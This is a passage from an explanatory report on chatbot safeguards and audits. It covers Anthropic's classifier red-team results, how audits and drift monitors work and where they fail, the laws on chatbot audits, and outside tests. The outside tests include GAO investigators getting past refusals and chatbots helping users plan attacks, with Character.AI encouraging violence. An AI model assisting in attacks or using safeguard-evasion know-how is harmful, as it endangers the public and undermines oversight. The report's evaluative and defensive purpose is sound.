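Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6. The +6 score alone corresponds to a 99.8 percent probability of harm, but the average of all 16 scores is about −3.4, which corresponds to 3 percent. A harmful reply should score high for many tokens, so it will still be caught. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

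A second difficulty in training is that each example has one label for the whole exchange, so a harmless opening counts as harmful if the reply later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards an uncertain score on any opening that appears in both harmful and harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to e^s(t). Tokens that the probe scores as harmless hardly count, so it can score the opening as safe with little penalty, while a confident false alarm gets a large weight. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

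The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and refuses if the total is too high.

Combining the two scores helps because they tend to be wrong about different exchanges. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another language-model classifier's did. On the same exchanges, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone or pairing two language-model classifiers. Yang similarly found that fixed rules complemented a language-model judge better than a second judge did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for their combinations on the test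 data, which somewhat overstates the performance of all of them, but equal weights for the probe and classifier did almost as well.

Several earlier experiments cited in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) had already put a probe before a classifier that uses more compute. One of them kept most of a language-model classifier's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

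### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack four systems in turn, including their own version of the first-generation system. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the trial. As in 2025, an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. The researchers classed an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

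| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand queries | Computation (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers (first generation) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then large | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 |
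| Probe, then probe and classifier (final) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 |

Four of the attacks on the first generation got the model to answer all eight questions, as did one of the two on the exchange classifier. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, red-teamers found no such attack on the final system. The final system also needed about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the first generation. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1 percent of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

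The vulnerability rate is the number of attack methods that got answers to at least six questions, divided by the number of queries sent while developing them. An attack that got answers to only five questions doesn't count, so the final system's rate doesn't mean that only one query in 198,000 obtained something harmful.

The differences also depend on very few events. At the first generation's rate, the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the red-teamers found two. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. For the final system, that chance is about 15 percent. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap this large from the first generation would arise by chance about one time in twenty.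 That is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are stronger as a group, but not enough to rank them. This calculation also treats the queries as independent, although many came from the same people trying variations on one idea.

The rules also changed between trials. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave the red-teamers the old four, with their grading criteria, for practice. It also moved more of the reward to attacks that answered every question. The practice material should make attacks easier to develop, but the new questions might be easier or harder than the old ones, so the overall effect on the rates is unclear.

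Participants in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade of two classifiers, but none produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Outside the programme, expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty measures how hard a system is to defeat for the people who enter, and better-equipped attackers may do better. American and British government testers also examined several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released them with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says their findings strengthened its safeguards.

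Attacks that get past a classifier may also make the model's answers worse. Under two attacks that worked on the first generation of classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

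Anthropic has since used similar classifiers for cybersecurity. SC Media reported in June 2026 that a public bounty on Claude Fable 5's safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. Two attacks worked on particular tasks, which Anthropic described as simpler and as having both legitimate and harmful uses. These results suggest that the approach also works in cybersecurity, though the model and tasks were different.

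None of these trials covers conversations that the classifiers never check, so a low vulnerability rate does not show that those conversations are safe. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological classifiers on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

### Does the guarded model's training matter?

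Both times the vulnerability rate fell, Anthropic had also changed the guarded model. The two systems that guarded the same model, Claude Opus 4, had almost identical rates. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model made little difference, and cite the 2025 work as showing that the whole system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifier's strength.

The evidence for this comes from a random tenth of the prompts from the 2025 human trial, which Sharma and colleagues ran against several configurations:

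| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training prevented about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the classifiers prevented nearly all the rest. But the red-teamers wrote these prompts to get past a safety-trained model with classifiers in front of it. They often changed the meaning of a question to avoid detection, which is probably why even the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to so few. A prompt disguised like this gives the safety-trained model little reason to refuse, so the test was bound to make safety training look weak. The disguises were also aimed at the classifiers, so the fact that they still stopped most of these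 prompts is evidence in their favour.

The table also lacks a row for both classifiers protecting a model without safety training. The results show that classifiers add a lot to a safety-trained model, but without that row they don't show that safety training stops mattering once the classifiers are in place.

Safety training has also improved since then, as GPT-6 Astra's results on biology attack prompts suggest, so the small gap between 16 and 14 percent may reflect a 2024 model more than safety training in general. But the faulty early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested still depended on its external safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues' view is therefore plausible for the models they tested, but the evidence for it is too weak to rule out that the rates fell because the guarded model changed.

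### What 0.05 percent means for ordinary users

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect on ordinary users with a shadow deployment, in which a developer runs a new filter on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. They ran the final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent, so it would have refused about 5 in every 10,000 exchanges.

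This is a good way to measure flags on real users' traffic rather than on a designed benchmark. It can't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody has labelled the exchanges it let through.

The final system's refusal rate on production traffic was about a third lower than the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the first-generation system. Anthropic reports a fall of 87 percent, but that is relative to the original system's 0.38 percent, which was measured with different rules, thresholds and traffic. The exchange classifier and the cascade of two classifiers refused slightly less than the final system, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent, but needed much more compute.

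An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask a chatbot about dangerous chemicals or viruses, so a filter could block many legitimate scientists and still flag only a tiny share of requests. Sharma and colleagues found that false refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

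The flag rate also depends on how cautiously the developer sets the boundary for blocking requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the company launched this more capable model, it blocked almost all biology questions, including many that were very likely harmless. SecurityWeek reported early data indicating that at least 95 percent of sessions ran without a switch to a less capable model, so up to 5 percent may have included one. A session can contain many questions, and these classifiers also covered cybersecurity, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent.

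In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, switches caused by biology questions fell by about 85 percent. The company says the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but does not report how many harmful requests each version misses.

### Why the results don't carry over to self-harm or emotional dependence

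Anthropic designed these classifiers for a narrow purpose. When it introduced the safeguards in 2025, it said they were not meant to address problems unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or attacks that work on only some questions.

The second exclusion makes sense for weapons, where a person needs many detailed answers, but not for suicide, where one bad reply at the wrong moment may be enough to cause harm. Under the red-team trials' standard, a system that gave harmful answers to five of eight questions would have no high-risk vulnerability, which is too lenient for a chatbot that talks to people in crisis.

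People at risk are also not usually attacking the chatbot. They may describe their situation openly and get a harmful reply without seeking one, so how long skilled attackers take to defeat a filter has little bearing on these users' safety.

A refusal is also a much better outcome for questions about weapons than for questions about self-harm, where blocking a careful answer can do harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open input filter trained from a written constitution, points out that messages about self-harm may encourage it or seek support, so identifying the subject is not enough. The filter covers a wide range of harms, and its smaller version missed an average of 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones across seven public tests. Its developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the tests. The tests contain many difficult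 cases, so these figures can't be compared directly with a flag rate on live traffic, but they are a reason not to expect a rate of 0.05 percent from a broad filter.

Emotional dependence fits the method even less well. The classifiers check each exchange for forbidden content, and the graders compare an answer with a list of technical details. Someone who gradually replaces their friends with a chatbot may never receive a reply that a reviewer would consider harmful. The harm would come from how often they talk to it and what the replies encourage over weeks or months, which a score averaged over 16 tokens can't measure. A developer could write rules against particular replies, such as ones that discourage a user from seeing friends, and train a classifier on them, but would still need separate evidence that blocking or changing those replies helps the user.

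Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers suicide and self-harm under mental health evaluations, separately from weapons risks. It reports that the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved its handling of them. A service can therefore keep the same strong biological safeguards across versions while its model gets worse at handling other harmful requests.

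## How a live chatbot is audited

Detecting a decline like that requires testing the new version on the same kinds of request as the old one. An audit can do this, but there is no agreed way to run one. The US Government Accountability Office (2024) noted in *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* that a lack of standards can make test results for AI models hard to interpret. Still, auditors have to answer much the same questions in any audit meant to produce a usable number.

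### Designing the test

An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot treats teenagers in distress should write down what counts as a failure before reading any replies, because almost any reply can look excusable afterwards. A law can supply some of the criteria. California's Adam's Law, a 2026 statute on children's use of companion chatbots, lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). A grader can check for some of these, such as a claim to be human, from a single reply, but others, such as praise that is "disproportionate to the context", call for judgement.

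The criteria should also cover excessive caution, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything will pass. Adam's Law expressly lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse and bullying, so an auditor could reasonably count a refusal to give it as a failure.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The California statute lets operators connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. An auditor who relied on the news report would fail services that comply with the law by using the crisis line option.

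The auditor next chooses the prompts, which can be single questions or messages from a tester playing a persona, such as a 15-year-old who has stopped seeing friends. The account settings have to match the persona. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), explains that chatbot apps in California will largely learn a user's age bracket from a signal sent by the device's operating system or app store. A tester who types "I'm 14" into an adult account may therefore never see the protections that a 14-year-old would get. Some children will use adult accounts, so this case is worth testing too, but the auditor should report results from the two kinds of account separately.

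Longer test conversations cost more and can change an audit's result. If a fault appears in one turn out of a thousand, independently each time, it will appear in about 5 percent of 50-turn conversations, so the same chatbot can look much better when faults are counted per turn than per conversation. Long conversations can also expose failures that build up gradually. A fixed script makes it easy to compare two versions of a chatbot, but the script stops making sense once the chatbot says something its writer did not anticipate. A simulated user can adapt, but each run will be different.

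Because replies vary, the auditor should also send each prompt more than once. If a prompt produces a harmful reply in 2 percent of runs, the auditor needs about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Repeating a prompt adds less information about the overall rate of harmful replies than sending a different one, though. If an auditor runs 100 prompts ten times each, and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 replies carry about as much information on the overall rate as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 182, replies to different prompts.

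Someone then has to grade the replies. If 10 of 1,000 are harmful, and an automatic grader catches 9 of them but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, it will flag about 29 in total. The audit would then report a harmful reply rate of 2.9 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. Having people read every flagged reply corrects most of this error. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many harmful ones the grader misses.

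A useful report gives the number of trials and a range for the rate, not just a percentage. For each fault, the developer needs the full conversation, the date, the account settings and, if known, the model version, because a fault is hard to repair if nobody can reproduce it. The retest after a repair should include some prompts the developer has never seen, because training on a test's own cases can raise the score without improving behaviour elsewhere, as it did with Anthropic's ethical dilemmas.

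### How many conversations are enough

Suppose an auditor samples *n* conversations at random from ordinary use, and a share *p* of all conversations contain a harmful reply. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate that is still reasonably possible if the auditor finds no harmful replies.

An auditor who finds no harmful replies in 300 random trials can't rule out a true rate of about 1 percent, because at that rate about one such audit in twenty would still find none. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 harmful conversations daily.

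Rarer faults are much harder to find. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has just under a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it. The auditor would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. The same service would produce about 100 harmful conversations every day.

This is why auditors mostly use prompts chosen to elicit harm. Suppose the fault occurs only in conversations about self-harm, which make up one in a thousand, and the chatbot goes wrong in a tenth of those. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. But testing 30 conversations about self-harm gives a 96 percent chance of finding the fault, about the same as testing 30,000 random ones.

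An audit that tests only conversations about self-harm might, for example, report a failure rate of around 10 percent, a thousand times the rate in ordinary use. Estimating the rate in ordinary use means multiplying the audit's rate by the share of real conversations that are about self-harm, which usually only the operator can estimate. The result is right only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and auditors often make theirs harder on purpose. Targeted tests also find faults only in the subjects auditors thought to target, so a random sample is still worth having, even though it is inefficient.

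Targeted prompts also reduce the number of conversations needed to retest a chatbot after a repair. If a repair halves the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent, an auditor needs about 2,300 conversations with each version for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. On harder prompts, where the same repair might halve the rate from 20 to 10 percent, about 200 conversations with each version would be enough.

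### Who runs the audit

A company testing its own product has the most information. It can draw prompts from its logs and automatically repeat every test that an earlier version failed whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a filter. But these regression tests mostly detect faults the company already knows about. If the developers keep tuning the model until it passes a fixed set of prompts, the set gradually stops measuring anything except performance on those prompts. The company also decides which results to publish.

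Outside testers under contract can try new prompts and may have less incentive to pass the product. With internal access, they can also switch off one safeguard at a time, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the company normally decides what the testers may examine and for how long, and it may revise the model between the test and the release. A commissioned test of a model is also weak evidence about a deployer's product, because the deployer may add its own instructions and filters.

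Covert testers sign up for the public product without telling the company. They get the same service as other users, with whatever age checks, memory settings and filters are active that day, and the company can't prepare a special version for them. However, they have little ability to explain failures. When a harmful reply appears, they can't tell whether the filter missed it or wasn't running, and the company may update the service during the test.

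Testers' accounts can distort the results, because OpenAI and Anthropic can both be stricter with users they consider risky. A tester who sends 300 alarming messages from one account may soon be measuring how the service treats a suspected abuser. New accounts avoid this, but they miss problems that arise only when a chatbot remembers months of earlier conversations.

For these reasons, I don't expect any one of these arrangements to replace the others. A covert test can show that users are exposed to a fault, and auditors with internal access can then find out why.

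### The time between audits

An audit, however good, covers a chatbot only as it was on the day of the test. If a company audits its chatbot every 90 days, a fault that arises at a random time between audits goes undetected for 45 days on average, assuming the next audit is certain to detect it. If the repair takes another 14 days, users are exposed to the fault for an average of 59 days.

Detection is rarely certain. If each audit has an independent chance *d* of finding the fault, the average time to discovery is

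45 + 90 × (1 − d) / d days.

With *d* at 50 percent, that is 135 days. With *d* at 10 percent, roughly the chance of catching a one-in-10,000 fault with 1,000 random conversations, it is 855 days. Auditing twice as often would halve this to about 428 days. Targeted prompts that raise *d* to 90 percent would cut it to 55 days without extra audits, so a company with a weak test should probably improve the test before auditing more often.

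Most faults probably arise when something changes. Many will follow a change the company made, and a regression test that day can catch those within hours. Periodic audits matter more for changes the company did not make or did not notice, such as new slang or a new kind of user.

### Watching the traffic between audits

An operator can also monitor the service continuously. But nobody labels messages as they arrive, so a moderation filter can become less accurate without any error signal. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026, since corrected), Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels because it tracks only the filter's scores.

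The monitor stores a set of reference scores from normal traffic and compares them with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For any score *x*, let F(x) be the share of messages that scored *x* or lower. The monitor calculates

D = the largest value, over all x, of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 95 percent of the reference messages scored 0.2 or lower but only 60 percent of recent ones did, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit. Leong set that limit by running 50 streams of harmless prompts, recording the largest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

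Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: reworded harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean form of English), long texts with a harmful passage inside, known attack prompts, and attack prompts made by automatic search. Leong tested each kind against four filters, including Llama Guard 3, with 20 random orderings and two window sizes, for 800 runs. A detection counted as valid only if the alarm came after the switch and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream of harmless prompts.

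The monitor met that standard in 694 runs, or 86.8 percent. In the other 106, it detected the change but also raised a false alarm, either before the switch or on the harmless stream. With the shorter window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 messages after the switch. On a busy service, that would take seconds, compared with 45 days for a quarterly audit.

That comparison overstates the monitor's performance, because the test streams changed abruptly from harmless prompts to almost entirely harmful ones, which real traffic would rarely do. In a simulation with one filter, this kind of monitor needed about 20 percent of messages to change before it detected the shift in 80 percent of runs. A different statistic, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when only 4 percent of messages changed, but it took about 930 messages. Both are far too insensitive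 to detect a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000.

More fundamentally, Leong points out that a filter's scores can change without the filter becoming less accurate. A filter that suddenly gives many high scores may be correctly flagging a wave of harmful messages. In the test with long texts, Leong's software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so for 200 of the 300 texts the filters received only harmless surrounding text. The alarms still went off, which suggests that the monitor was responding to unfamiliar text rather than to harm.

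The monitor can also miss attacks, which is a worse problem. Leong collected 22 attack prompts that had made one filter score harmful content as safe. The monitor on that filter failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked like those of ordinary messages. The method is therefore weakest when the filter is confidently wrong, which is when the operator most needs a warning.

False alarms would also be a practical nuisance, since they occurred on 2 to 10 percent of the harmless streams, depending on the filter. If those rates held on a service that fed a million messages a day through the monitor in streams of 500, its staff would get about 40 to 190 false alarms daily. For one filter, the rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent when Leong used harmless prompts from several sources, such as code and creative writing, without resetting the limit. An operator could reduce false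 alarms by calibrating on its own traffic and checking only a sample.

I think such a monitor is best used to decide when to look more closely. After an alarm, staff can label a sample of recent messages to check whether the filter is making more mistakes. The absence of an alarm doesn't justify skipping the next audit.

### What the law requires

Companies have mostly decided for themselves which tests to run and how often, but some laws now set minimum requirements. Depending on the law, these are a test, a report or an independent audit.

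| Law | Who it covers | Testing or risk assessment | Regular reporting | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No set schedule | Yearly, from 1 July 2027 | None |
| California Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Operators of companion chatbots that admit children | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, from 1 July 2027 | Summary of each audit | By 1 January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years |
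| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Model developers | Evaluation, including adversarial testing, at no fixed interval | Serious incidents, as they occur | None under these rules |
| EU Digital Services Act, rules for the largest services | Designated online platforms and search engines | Risk assessment at least yearly | Transparency reports every six months | At least yearly |

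California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to publish details of it. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts.

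The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, the detector has improved, or the detector has started flagging song lyrics by mistake. It also leaves out people whom the chatbot failed to refer. An earlier draft of the law, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have required regular independent audits. It would also have made operators report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, which is closer to a measure of harmful exposure. Neither duty appears in the summary of the enacted law in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

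Adam's Law goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start that July. It uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risks to them and summarise the results of any evaluations. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is sensible because developers can train on public benchmarks, but the operator still chooses the tests and sets the pass mark.

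The independent auditor mainly reviews documents. The auditor reports whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes the records of tests that the operator ran on its own safeguards. The report's required contents don't include any test by the auditor, who could in principle complete it without using the chatbot. The lead auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury, and the operator may not make payment depend on the result.

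An audit of documents can find things that a test of outputs can't, such as a fault the company knew about but never fixed, or a safety team with no authority to delay a release, but it can't establish how often the chatbot gives harmful replies. A company could have orderly records and a dangerous product, or the reverse, so readers of an audit summary need to know which kind of audit it was.

The interval between audits is also long. The final law requires one every two years, whereas the committee's analysis of a June draft describes annual audits. A fault that arises at a random moment would last a year on average before the next audit, even if that audit were certain to find it. The law requires an earlier audit before a substantial modification that increases the risk to children, but the operator assesses that risk, so a change whose danger the operator fails to recognise won't trigger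 one.

CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed two other California bills. One covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The European rules cover different parts of the service. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to test general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Because this duty applies to the model, the tests may not cover a deployer's filters and instructions. The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. It does not require these audits for a chatbot outside a designated service, even if many vulnerable people use it.

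## What outside audits found

California's first compulsory independent audits are not due until 2029, so the outside evidence so far comes mainly from a government watchdog, university researchers and advocacy groups. They tested finished products with the model's training, the filters and the account rules all active, so their results describe the combined safeguards that users encounter but seldom show which safeguard was at fault.

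### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms at the time. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. They asked each platform for a plan, then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

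In less than 12 hours, each of the four platforms supplied information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. According to GAO's summary page, none of the information was new, but the platforms compiled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

Each platform also refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, points out that the written report describes safeguards that were triggered and then circumvented, while GAO's Kevin Walsh told reporters that they failed. Both descriptions are fair, since every service detected something wrong at least once but none stopped the investigators.

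Investigators could get past a service's safeguards even after triggering them, in two ways. The service might detect the danger but respond too weakly, for example by blocking one message and then handling the next normally. Or it might detect only the blunt early requests and miss the later ones that produced the plan. A weak response calls for lasting consequences, such as a stricter threshold for the rest of the conversation, while missed requests call for better training or a better classifier. GAO's results table doesn't show which explanation applies, because it gives only a single yes or no per platform for whether safeguards triggered and another for whether the investigators got past them.

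Readers also can't calculate an attack success rate from the results without a count of attempts. Suppose investigators send 200 messages to each of two services, and the first gives a usable answer to 2 percent of them and the second to half. If the attempts are independent, the first service still has a 98 percent chance of giving at least one usable answer, so both would almost certainly get a "yes" in the table. The 12-hour limit gives some idea of the effort involved, but GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

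GAO ran only one test per platform. A team that succeeded against a typical platform just 47 percent of the time would still succeed against all four in about one such study in twenty. GAO also replaced the platforms' names with letters in its results, so readers can't rank the companies.

These results don't contradict the much better ones from the red-team trials of Anthropic's classifiers, because neither of GAO's scenarios involved the kinds of weapon those classifiers cover. But GAO's results suggest that protection can be much weaker in related subjects that are also very dangerous.

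The four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security, and that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Repeating the tests would show whether the improvements worked. GAO had warned the previous December, in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

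### Ten chatbots and users who hint at violence

GAO's investigators tried to defeat the safeguards. In a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group that has also published two reports on chatbots and child safety, the main difficulty was noticing what the user intended. The two organizations collected 720 replies from ten chatbots between November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika, and reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys.

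The testers posed as people planning attacks, then asked about weapons and places to target. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the prompts contained clues, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of misogynist forums, that a chatbot could use to work out what was going on. Graders recorded whether each reply assisted the user and whether it discouraged violence. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, CCDH defines discouragement as recognising the violent intent and warning of safety, moral or legal consequences.

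CCDH's own summary of its report *Killer Apps*, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, states that eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped. The differences between products were very large:

- Perplexity assisted in 100 percent of its replies and Meta AI in 97 percent.
- Snapchat's My AI and Claude each refused more than half the time. Claude's share was 68 percent.
- Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of replies, and no other chatbot did so consistently.
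- Character.AI actively encouraged violence in seven cases, as *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* quotes from the report.

If the replies were split evenly, each chatbot gave 72. A share near 70 percent would then have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, or more if replies within one conversation tend to resemble each other. The gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too wide to be chance, but chance could easily explain a ten-point difference between two chatbots.

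Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused. If both percentages cover the same replies, at least 8 percent of its replies warned the user without counting as refusals. A warning attached to useful information does little to stop someone who has already decided to act, so the refusal figure better measures what an attacker could get. For someone still undecided, the warning may matter more.

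A question about the location of a public building is harmless on its own. Here the danger came from the user's earlier messages, so a filter that checked only the latest one would probably let the question through. The same weakness led Anthropic to replace its separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that reads both. Claude's results suggest that a service can often connect such a question to the earlier messages, but they don't show whether the model's training or something outside the model is responsible.

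Refusal rates are also easier to interpret alongside the rate of false refusals. Several of the companies said they had made safety changes after the tests, which were a few months old when CCDH published the results in March 2026.

### One request, four levels of protection

Researchers at McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI between May and June 2026. They used long adversarial conversations about the kinds of harm covered by Canada's proposed online safety law. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reports that about one attack in three ended with the chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it.

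The auditors also put versions of the same request to all four products. Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, and ChatGPT's responses fell between those two. Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started.

Claude did well with two separate testers, but in the same spring it gave GAO usable information for an attack. The subjects differed, and the model versions may have differed too. Even without those differences, the results are compatible, since a chatbot can refuse most requests and still help a determined person with several hours to spend. Meta AI's results are harder to interpret. It assisted in 97 percent of its replies in CCDH's test, then blocked the McGill request outright. Meta may have improved its safeguards between the two tests, or its filter may simply recognise the McGill request easily.

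### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after its launch

The audit closest to a controlled experiment concerns teenagers. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, running more than 4,000 prompts in total. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

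That rating covers very mixed results. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that it generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Most of the serious failures were omissions. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals testers considered warranted, and it fell below the institute's 95 percent threshold on three of five severe harms.

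The institute's clinical reviewers had marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource. Geoffrey Fowler, who writes as a member of the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026) that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 23 percent afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 percent, but ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

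If naming a hotline were the only kind of referral that counted, a chatbot that did so only 23 percent of the time would miss far more than one referral in four. The institute must therefore have counted other kinds in its overall figure, and the apparent failure rate depends heavily on which kinds count. The fall from 33 to 23 percent could easily be chance if each round used 100 prompts, but it would be hard to explain by chance if each used 300.

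Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said that answers in a crisis had become shorter and generally better in substance, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The shorter length may be part of the explanation. When Hu and colleagues had a model rewrite flagged replies, the shorter versions sometimes lost the helpline too.

OpenAI disputes the finding on referrals. It told Fried that, in its larger-scale data, the hotline resources displayed to under-18 users increased over the period. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the institute's figures, because a count of hotlines displayed, like the referral counts that California will collect, can rise even if the share of appropriate replies falls. The count may also include notices shown outside the chatbot's reply. OpenAI could settle much of the disagreement by publishing the share of under-18 conversations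 about suicide in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

#### Parental alerts and age detection

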